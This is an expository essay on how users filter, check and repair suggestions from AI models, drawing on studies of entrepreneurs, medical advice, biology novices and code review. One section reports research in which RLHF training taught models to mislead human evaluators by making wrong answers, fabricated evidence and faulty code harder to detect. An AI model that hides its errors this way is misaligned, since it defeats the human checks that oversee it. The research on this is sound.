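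An experiment with 640 small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya shows more clearly how users choose among a model's suggestions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could consult through WhatsApp. The others received business guides, which almost nobody used. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the average entrepreneur received nearly two dozen in all.

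The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different advice to follow. The weaker performers were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can easily lose money. The stronger performers picked changes that suited their own business, such as a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted or another source of power during blackouts.

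In the terms used for checkers, both groups had about the same $p$ but different values of $t$ and $f$. The result for the weaker businesses also shows that uplift can be negative. An entrepreneur who follows bad advice loses money as well as time, and may not discover for months that the advice caused the loss.

The evidence about how the owners chose is weaker than the evidence about what happened to their businesses. Otis and colleagues describe their analysis of questions and advice as exploratory. Business success is also only a rough measure of judgement, because an owner with more savings or a better location might succeed with a suggestion that would ruin someone else.

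For a while there seemed to be much stronger evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about more than a thousand scientists at a large company who had received an AI tool for proposing new materials. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* lists the paper's main claims as 44% more materials discovered and an 81% rise in productivity for the top tenth of scientists. Toner-Rodgers reported that the best scientists gained more because they recognised promising suggestions, while others wasted time testing bad ones. The paper became the most cited work for the idea that experts benefit more because they check better.

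MIT has disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research itself. The paper therefore cannot serve as evidence about experts and AI, however well its reported findings fit the cost formula. Some later work that treats the point as established may rely on this paper.

### How experts get it wrong

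Expert checkers get tired. If fatigue halves an expert's $t$, the expected number of false leads and the reading time both double. At $p = 0.08$, the model then saves time only if a false lead takes less than about 26 hours, instead of 57. A tired reader also won't notice having skipped correct answers, and so may conclude that the model had nothing to offer.

Heelan came close to this. After reading o3's report of the new flaw, he realised that his proposed fix for the old one was not good enough. He then went back through the earlier reports and found that some had pointed out the problem. He doubts that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice, given how many were false.

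Other reports in the same batch contained the same inadequate repair that he had proposed. An expert and a model can make the same mistake, just as two models can, perhaps because both follow usual practice. Someone who reads a proposed repair that they would have made themselves is likely to accept it.

Overtrust is a different failure, in which people who could find an error do not look for it. The disowned MIT paper had impressed many qualified readers. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that two of MIT's leading economists had praised the paper and that the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service had referred to it. This happened partly because readers can check a paper's reasoning but usually have to trust its account of where the data came from.

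Errors can also survive when readers could check them against existing knowledge. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a published paper that used AI to predict what enzymes do. Researchers checked the predictions and found hundreds of errors, but their correction received only a fraction of the attention the paper did. Finding the errors took painstaking work and deep knowledge of the field, and brought little reward.

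Mathematicians have accepted false proofs too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It was accepted until Percy Heawood found a gap eleven years later. Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen showed in 1891 that it was also flawed. Testing the claim on actual maps could not have exposed either mistake, because the claim is true. The only way to find the errors was to read the arguments, and for a decade nobody read them closely enough. Heawood used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough.

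## Whether users without expertise can filter answers

Unlike the mechanic, the owner of the diesel car may find all ten of the model's explanations believable and so be unable to rule any out by reading them. The owner would need a way to filter them that doesn't require knowing about engines.

### Substitutes for expertise

| Method | What the car owner does | Can it expose a mistake that models make confidently and share? |
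|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Asks the same question in several fresh conversations | No, because the mistake keeps coming back |
| A second model | Asks another company's model | Only if that model doesn't share the mistake |
| Follow-up questions | Asks how a diesel engine ignites its fuel, then whether it has spark plugs | Only if the model contradicts itself |
| Sources | Looks up the fault in the car's manual | Yes, if the owner finds the right page and understands it |
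| Trying it out | Swaps the relay and turns the key | Yes, if the owner can see that the repair failed |

Asking again, asking another model and asking follow-up questions all rely on what models have learned, so they miss many of the mistakes that a model repeats or shares with other models. Checking an answer against the manual or the car doesn't depend on what any model has learned, but testing a repair on the car can be expensive. If an owner replaces the fuel pump on a model's advice and the car still won't start, they have paid for a new pump and ruled out only one explanation.

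### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

An early experiment suggested that ordinary people can get a lot of help from a chatbot that is often wrong. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and let them consult an Anthropic chatbot however they liked. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per story question, too little time to read the story.

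| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

Participants answering the exam questions found it useful to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions. For the stories, participants asked the chatbot for a quotation and then searched for it in the text. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

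The results came from only four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth participant from each group who did far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real user would not, although their accuracy improved by less than a percentage point between the first and second halves. They sometimes believed false claims that the model made confidently. The group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 exam questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong.

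The participants may have done little filtering. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise took the chatbot's word. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so this pattern alone doesn't show that participants failed to filter.

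But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could explain the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, which gives the 57% they scored alone. The chatbot was also right 57% of the time when asked plainly. If people copy it whenever they don't know, they score

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75,$$

which is what Bowman and colleagues measured. This assumes that the chatbot does as well on the questions people don't know as on the others, which may be generous. The same calculation gives 72% for the stories, a little below the measured 77%. There, a participant could check a quotation against the text, so some real filtering is more plausible.

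Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, where people's own knowledge would help less. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 got exactly three of each participant's four questions right. Participants knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and they received the earlier participants' tactics as guidelines. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but copying the chatbot's direct answers would have given them 75%.

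The published figures give a rough estimate of how well these participants filtered answers. The chatbot's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still ended up right in 72 of them. In the other 576 cases, where the direct answer was right, participants were right about 82% of the time and wrong in about 100 cases, so they lost more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. As checkers of the chatbot's direct answers, they had a true acceptance rate $t$ of about 0.82 and a false acceptance rate $f$ of about 0.63, so their acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.3.

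In 20 of the 72 rescues, GPT-3.5 happened to support the right answer during the conversation, so those rescues didn't come from good questioning. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Questioning can therefore work without expertise, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs are consistent. Novices would find it harder to spot errors in a model that is more coherent but no more accurate.

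Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Asking a model to argue the other side takes very little effort, so it may be worth doing before accepting an important answer.

### Looking for sources

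A web search gives the user evidence from outside the model, but the user still has to interpret it. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They did no better than the model. Half of them worked without further help and averaged 74%, while the rest also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 and averaged 73%.

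The search made participants more confident in the model's answer even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have gained confidence in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. For example, a model might describe a legal rule correctly and then misapply it. A reader without legal training who looked up the rule and found it was correct could easily conclude that the whole answer was right.

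Whether people search before or after reading the model's answer may matter. Another ten people searched the web without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but another two scored only 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that the model's answer held people back. Still, people who search before reading the model's answer avoid the problem of looking only for evidence that supports it. The earlier participants avoided the same problem by asking for facts first.

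### Choosing among a chatbot's suggestions

The most direct measurement of how well the public filters answers comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of imaginary medical problems. Some could consult one of three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. Everyone had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms, which were compared with doctors' lists of relevant conditions.

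| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the model's answer, when it received the full description | 95% on average |
| In the conversation between the model and a user | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| In the user's final answer | Below 34.5% for every model |

The fall from 95% to about 70% has little to do with filtering. Users had to describe the problem themselves, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the opening message left out important information. The next fall reflects how people used the suggestions they received. Even on the most favourable reading of the figures, users failed to name a relevant condition after 47% of the conversations that mentioned one.

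The users chose only slightly better than chance. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Their selection therefore raised the odds that a condition was correct by a factor of about 1.2. The factor was 1.3 for the people who questioned GPT-3.5, and would be 9 for a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

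The chatbots also made people worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that chatbot users had. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they chose the correct care, and about 43% of all participants did so.

Some of the apparent failure to filter may be due to a lack of effort. Participants received a flat £2.25, were not ill themselves, and may not have written down every condition they thought possible. They might also have left out a condition because they thought it was minor, not wrong. But the conversations could contain enough information to do better. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time.

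One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have withheld some details of the problem and then used them to test the chatbot's suggestions. This tactic takes no medical knowledge, and a suggestion that also explains a symptom the model wasn't told about has passed a small independent test. It works only if the model can answer without the withheld details.

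### Wrong answers that look right

How confident an answer sounds is a particularly poor guide to its accuracy when training has rewarded the model for sounding right. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters miss mistakes, the model can get a higher reward by making its mistakes harder to notice instead of making fewer of them.

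Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small open models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They measured how often people accepted wrong outputs before and after RLHF training. For the question-answering model, they tried two sources of reward, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

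| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, rewarded by judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, rewarded by general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, if at all. In the first case, evaluators had to decide which of two answers was right, and after the model's training they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Even if they had accepted every right answer, an $f$ of 65.1% would mean acceptance multiplied the odds by only 1.5, compared with 2.4 before training.

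The trained models got past some of the checks that people use in place of expertise. On the passages, the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which readers noticed. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests and were also harder to read.

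The ten evaluators who checked programs were students with experience in Python, the programming language used, so they were not novices. They could also run the code. They had ten minutes per program, while the people checking passages had three minutes for about 5,000 words. More time would probably have helped, though the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes on them.

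The programming result also depends on an unusual reward. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people in an earlier trial had checked programs in roughly that way. When they rewarded models for correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less. Developers now often reward models for passing automatic checks, so the effect on current models could be very different, depending on how thorough those checks are. But the experiment shows how a user's checks can become less reliable even when the user keeps checking in the same way.

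### When copying the model is enough

A person who can't filter can still gain a lot from a model that is much more accurate than they are. The biology study by Zhang and colleagues seems to be mainly an example of this. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten of them had no science background and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and they mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI models. Participants in the AI condition could compare answers from several leading models from 2025, while those in the other condition had only the ordinary internet.

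The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Novices with models also beat biology experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts could search the internet but not use models, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On questions about human pathogens, for example, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts led on the fourth set, molecular biology, by 33% to 25%.

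The models alone usually did better than the novices who used them. On molecular biology, the models scored 49%, about twice the novices' score. On the pathogen questions, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with models. The average model also scored 41% by itself, so the novices could have matched their score by copying an average model's answers.

Some 83% of participants tried to verify what they got from a model, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers of different models. But novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so novices' own corrections may have done more harm than good. The novices were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for those without models.

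The study's best evidence of filtering comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found that some questions had been posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that set early, so it is hard to know how much of the novices' lead came from good judgement. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting good answers from them.

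A novice who copies a model's answers can be only as accurate as the model, whose accuracy is $p$. If the models had been right only 5% of the time, these novices would have done about as well by copying them as they did with the internet alone. To get reliable help from a model that is usually wrong, they would have needed a way to tell which answers were wrong.

### What a failed attempt tells a beginner

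With a model that is right 8% of the time, the expert who read the answers first had to test only 1.6 of them on average. A beginner who can't tell right answers from wrong ones by reading has to test an average of 12.5. The beginner's extra tests take about 22 minutes if each test takes two minutes, and cost more than £2,000 if each uses up a £200 part.

This assumes that a failed try always means bad advice. A beginner may also carry out good advice badly. If that happens two times out of three, finding a suggestion and making it work takes 37.5 tries on average. Each failure also says much less about the suggestion. Before the first try, the suggestion has an 8% chance of being right. After a failure, the chance is still

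$$\frac{0.08 \times \frac{2}{3}}{0.08 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.92} \approx 5.5\%.$$

Someone who always carried out advice correctly could reject a suggestion after one failure. A beginner who often makes mistakes learns almost nothing from one failure and has to decide whether to repeat the attempt or try something else.

Such ambiguous failures are common in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance. All could use the internet and attempt each task as often as they liked, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

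So few people completed the whole sequence that the trial provides little evidence about whether models help people do so. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The individual tasks provide better evidence about filtering. Among the people with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the people with models also finished about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

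On a DNA assembly task, models gave no clear benefit and frequently proposed the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. This fits the paper's suggestion that beginners may not recognise wrong or incomplete answers, but the trial did not measure how often participants believed such answers.

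Feedback may explain the difference between the tasks. Someone growing cells can see within days whether the cells are doing well, and can change the method before starting again. In the DNA task, participants could get a test result within a day of submitting a sample, but they first had to choose the materials and complete several steps. A failure could come from the model's advice or from their own handling, and the result would not necessarily show which.

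The models may also have given better advice about growing cells, which would produce the same pattern without any difference in filtering. The trial can't separate these explanations. Participants seemed to learn that the models had limits, because their belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because a video shows beginners what the work should look like, which makes problems easier to notice.

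*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a smaller study, gave participants feedback on almost every day's work. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The first two days generally ended with an overnight wait, and the growth the next morning showed whether the previous day's work had succeeded. Anyone who failed could make a second attempt.

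Three of the five ChatGPT users finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five participants without it. After the second attempt, four ChatGPT users and three of the others had finished. The second attempt helped the group without ChatGPT slightly more, but the groups are far too small to draw conclusions from a difference of one person. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which would have hidden some of the effect of bad advice.

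Even regular feedback did not catch every failure. Two of the seven people who finished had passed every step of their final attempt, but laboratory analysis did not find the intended product in their samples. Bacterial growth was easy to check but could wrongly indicate success, and without the final analysis, these participants would have believed that they had succeeded.

While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anyone can spot that mistake without training by looking at the machine, but the volunteers were still confused because they didn't know what to press instead.

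### How much feedback explains

Feedback from the task explains only part of the difference between the encouraging and discouraging results. It fits the poor results in medicine and on the law and Lojban questions, where people got no sign from the task that an answer had failed. It also fits the largest gap that Zhang and colleagues found, which was on part of a programming task. Novices with models scored 78% on that part and those without them scored 17%, and a person who runs a program can at least see whether it crashes. But novices in the same study also made large gains on written questions that gave no such feedback, and the models' accuracy explains those gains more easily.

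Feedback has to arrive while the user can still act on it. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answers only after they had committed to their own, so the feedback could improve their tactics on later questions but not their answer to the current one. Feedback also has to test what the user cares about. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the students who ran programs got feedback within seconds, but their tests missed the mistakes that mattered.

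Some failures can do so much harm that users can't rely on trial and error. Two participants in the medical study described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second advice might discover that it was wrong only when it was too late for treatment to help.

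## Repairing answers that are nearly right

Suppose all ten of the programmer's versions are broken, but one fails only when the dates span 29 February. The programmer adds a line to handle leap years, and the function works. Choosing among the ten versions would not have been enough, since none of them worked, but a user who can make repairs needs only one version that is close enough to fix.

A *near miss* is a wrong output that a user can correct with less effort than starting over. Near misses can make a model useful even when coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, is zero. Suppose a model tries ten times to write a program and fails each time, but its attempts save the programmer most of the work. A pass/fail test gives this model 0 out of 10, the same score as a model that writes nonsense ten times.

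### When repair costs less than trying again

A user with a wrong candidate can repair it, ask for new ones or do the job alone. Repair makes sense when finding and fixing the error costs less than the cheaper of the other two options. If false leads are rare enough to ignore, the rule is

$$c_{\text{find}} + c_{\text{fix}} < \min\left(\frac{g+r}{pt},\ H\right)$$

where $c_{\text{find}}$ and $c_{\text{fix}}$ are the costs of finding and fixing the error, and $H$ is the cost of working alone. The fraction is the average cost of getting a new correct answer and accepting it, with $g$ for generating each candidate and $r$ for reading it.

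Suppose an expert reads each answer in 15 minutes, accepts 90% of correct ones and would need 40 hours to do the task alone. If $p = 0.08$, finding a new correct answer takes about 3.5 hours on average, so a two-hour repair saves time. If $p = 0.5$, finding one takes 33 minutes, so trying again is faster than the same repair. If $p = 0$, new attempts never succeed, and repair is worthwhile whenever it takes less than 40 hours. Repair therefore matters most when the model is rarely right, provided its wrong answers are close enough to fix.

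A repair can also fail. If it works with probability $q$ and the user otherwise falls back on the next best option, it is worth trying only if it takes less than $q$ times as long as that option. When $p = 0.08$ and the repair has an even chance of working, the expert should spend at most an hour and three quarters on it.

### Finding the error and correcting it

Finding an error usually takes more skill than correcting it. Correcting the working-days function takes one line, but the programmer first has to notice that every failing pair of dates spans 29 February. In the earlier example of a false argument that a huge number is prime, a user could know that one step was wrong and still have no practical way to find it.

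Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested explaining an error separately from repairing it. They took 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests and had 16 people write explanations of what was wrong, two for each program. GPT-4 then tried to repair each program using either a person's explanation or its own. 33.3% of the repairs passed all the tests when GPT-4 used its own explanations, and 52.6% passed when it used human ones. On competition problems, the hardest group, the figures were 3.7% and 14.7%.

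GPT-4 wrote the corrections in both cases, so the improvement came from the explanations. GPT-4's explanations were inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human explanations in 7 of 80. Only two of the human explanations included code, but 23 proposed a large change to the program, so people sometimes supplied part of the solution as well as the diagnosis.

A user who can recognise a mistake may not need to know how to correct it. An accountant who sees that a spreadsheet taxes the same income twice can tell the model so without knowing how to write the correct formula.

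Intermediate results make errors easier to find. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, the user knows roughly what each result should look like, and every result after the first mistake is also wrong. The user can find the first mistake in at most four checks by checking the middle result, then the middle of whichever half contains the first mistake, and so on.

Sometimes correcting an error is harder than finding it. Heawood found the gap in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, but nobody proved the theorem until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did in 1976, with a computer's help. A failed repair can still lead to a weaker but useful result, such as Heawood's proof that five colours are enough for any map.

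### Code that needs more work

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, none was ready to use. Each had at least three kinds of fault, such as wrong core logic, missing documentation or too few tests.

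METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission usable. The estimate was 26 minutes for the four submissions that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that had failed. Even the failed submissions would have taken less time to fix than the 78 minutes the average task took from scratch. On these figures, a model with a usability score of zero would have saved almost half the time.

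METR calls the estimates very rough. The reviewers also had the maintainers' finished code for comparison, which makes faults easier to find. The tasks came from a METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, so any time saved on repairs did not make them faster overall.

That trial used models from early 2025, and METR has had trouble measuring the effect since. METR (2026) describes selection problems and proposes shorter, more intensive experiments. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* adds that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on one task is a poorer measure of their productivity.

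METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger follow-up. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by five models, nearly all of which had passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already adopted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each piece. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions were merely untidy, but others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

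The maintainers also rated how close each solution was to being acceptable, from 0% to 100%. When METR counted every solution above 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half as well as on the automatic tests, so many of the rejected solutions needed more than small fixes. But the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

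Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed 31 solutions to 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found valid work on only one of those problems. But they were looking for acceptable solutions, so near misses would not have counted.

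### What an expert saves by trying the model first

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much time professionals could save by reviewing a model's work before doing a task themselves. The OpenAI benchmark is based on real work in 44 occupations. Experts compared unlabelled outputs from models and professionals on 220 tasks, such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets.

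In the simplest version of the estimate, the expert runs the model once, reviews the output and does the whole task alone if it is not good enough. The average time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ is the review time, and $w$ is the share of outputs that experts prefer to the professional's work. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. If the expert instead keeps trying until an output is good enough, the average time is $(M+R)/w$. The table compares both approaches with an expert working alone, where a figure below 1 means that using the model is slower or more expensive.

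| Model | $w$ | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 produced its outputs 90 times as fast as the experts, but reviewing them and redoing the failures used up most of that advantage. An attempt saves time on average only if $wH > M+R$, where $w$ is the chance that the output is acceptable, $H$ is the time an expert needs to do the task, and $M$ and $R$ are the times needed to generate and review the output. With these figures, $w$ has to be above about 27%. GPT-4o's success rate was lower than that, so each extra attempt lost more time.

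Patwardhan and colleagues call the last stage "fix it", but their formula has the expert redo the entire task, so it leaves out the time saved by repairing an answer that is nearly right. METR's rough figures for code suggest that repair might take about half as long as starting from scratch. If the same were true of these tasks, one try with GPT-4o would make the expert 1.4 times as fast, instead of slower. Even a model whose work experts never preferred would save time if repairs took less than 295 minutes on average.

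Some of the failures seem usable. Other experts examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work, and most often judged them acceptable but not as good. Patwardhan and colleagues also think their formula underestimates the value of repeated tries, because a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. These figures include ties, unlike $w$ in the table. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.2 produced its outputs more than 11 times as fast as experts, but this seems to leave out review time. If review still takes 109 minutes, even a perfect model could make the expert at most 3.7 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, the formula for a single try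 gives a speedup of about 2.4 times, ignoring the model's running time.

Savings in ordinary work could be smaller, because GDPval's tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts and left out details such as where to find the data.

### When a model repairs its own work

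A model can also look for its own mistakes and try to correct them. Olausson and colleagues tested whether this is worth the computation by comparing repairs with the same number of fresh attempts. They gave programming problems to GPT-4 and two weaker models, and used tests to check whether each program was correct.

When GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 5% higher than when it wrote 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and made 10 repairs of each failure, its success rate was 3% lower than when it wrote 22 fresh programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that starting with more programs helps more than repeatedly repairing a bad one, because at least one program is more likely to be close to correct.

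The weaker models gained less consistently from repairing their own work. But when a stronger model explained their mistakes, they did better than when they relied on their own explanations or started again, whatever the budget. As with human explanations, a better diagnosis led to better repairs.

These results date from 2023. Newer reasoning models write out and revise their working before they answer, and coding agents run their programs, read the error messages and edit the code within a single attempt. Much of the repair that Olausson and colleagues counted separately therefore now contributes to the accuracy of each attempt, which makes their comparison a poor guide to how a user should divide a budget between repairs and fresh attempts today.

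Newer models may still need to be told to look for their mistakes. In one of the GDPval experiments, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its finished files to images and inspect them. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The instructions raised the share of outputs that experts preferred by five percentage points but left many faults for the user to find.

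### Checking a long task step by step

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If it works unattended, it gets all ten right only about 0.1% of the time ($0.5^{10}$). A user who can check only the final result needs 1,024 complete runs on average, or 10,240 steps. A user who checks each step and redoes it until it is right needs an average of two attempts per step, or 20 in total.

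Those 20 attempts are enough only if the checks are perfect. If each accepted step has a 95% chance of being right, the whole task is right about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). For the whole task to be right 95% of the time, each accepted step must be right about 99.5% of the time. Alternatively, a user with a reliable test of the final result could start again whenever the result failed. This would take about 33 attempts at individual steps on average, still far fewer than 10,240.

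In real projects, successes tend to cluster. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 57% of the steps in the long software projects that Zeng and colleagues studied. If the steps were independent, it would complete even a five-step project only 6% of the time. It actually completed 18.5% of its attempts, although the projects had up to 15 steps. Assuming independence can therefore make unattended work look less reliable than it is, and exaggerate how much a user gains by checking each step.

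The model may also be unable to do one of the steps. Coverage is then zero however many times it tries the task alone, but a user who can do that step by hand can still get the other nine from the model.

This model scores 0% on a pass/fail test and 90% on a test that gives partial credit for each step. The 90% is more informative for a user who can supply the missing step, but misleading for one who can't, because nine steps out of ten may be useless to them. Partial credit also counts a one-minute step the same as a one-week step, unless the tester weights them. The time a user needs to finish the job from the model's output would be a better measure of help, though it is harder to collect and varies between users.

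### When a near miss does more harm than an obvious failure

An obviously wrong answer wastes a few minutes, but people may use one that is almost right. For example, a payroll spreadsheet that is wrong only for employees who changed jobs during the year could underpay them for months. The errors that remain in a nearly right answer also tend to be hard to find, because the user or the tests have already caught the easy ones.

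The GDPval estimates of time saved don't count the harm from such mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis. If a reviewer missed one in ten of these, a catastrophic output would get through in about one attempt in 550. Each attempt with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes on average, so the savings would disappear if each missed catastrophe did more harm than losing about 400 hours of work.

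Correcting one error can also make a user less alert to others. If an answer contains three errors and the user has an 80% chance of noticing each one, the user finds all three only about half the time. The software submissions that METR reviewed in 2025 all had at least three kinds of fault, so fixing the most obvious one may still leave a lot to repair.

Some answers that look nearly right take longer to fix than to redo from scratch. The user has to understand an approach that somebody else chose, and if that approach is wrong, each correction may expose another problem. It is easy to keep going because there only ever seems to be one fault left. It helps to set a time limit, and to ignore the hours already spent and compare the remaining work with the work of starting again.

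A correction can also break something that worked before. After adding the line for leap years, the programmer should rerun the whole test program, including the pairs of dates that the function had already handled correctly.

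## Automated systems that generate and test candidates

A programmer who repairs a function, reruns the tests and repairs it again can leave the whole cycle to a computer. Several research systems work this way:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple starting solution.
2. A language model receives some of the best solutions so far and proposes altered versions.
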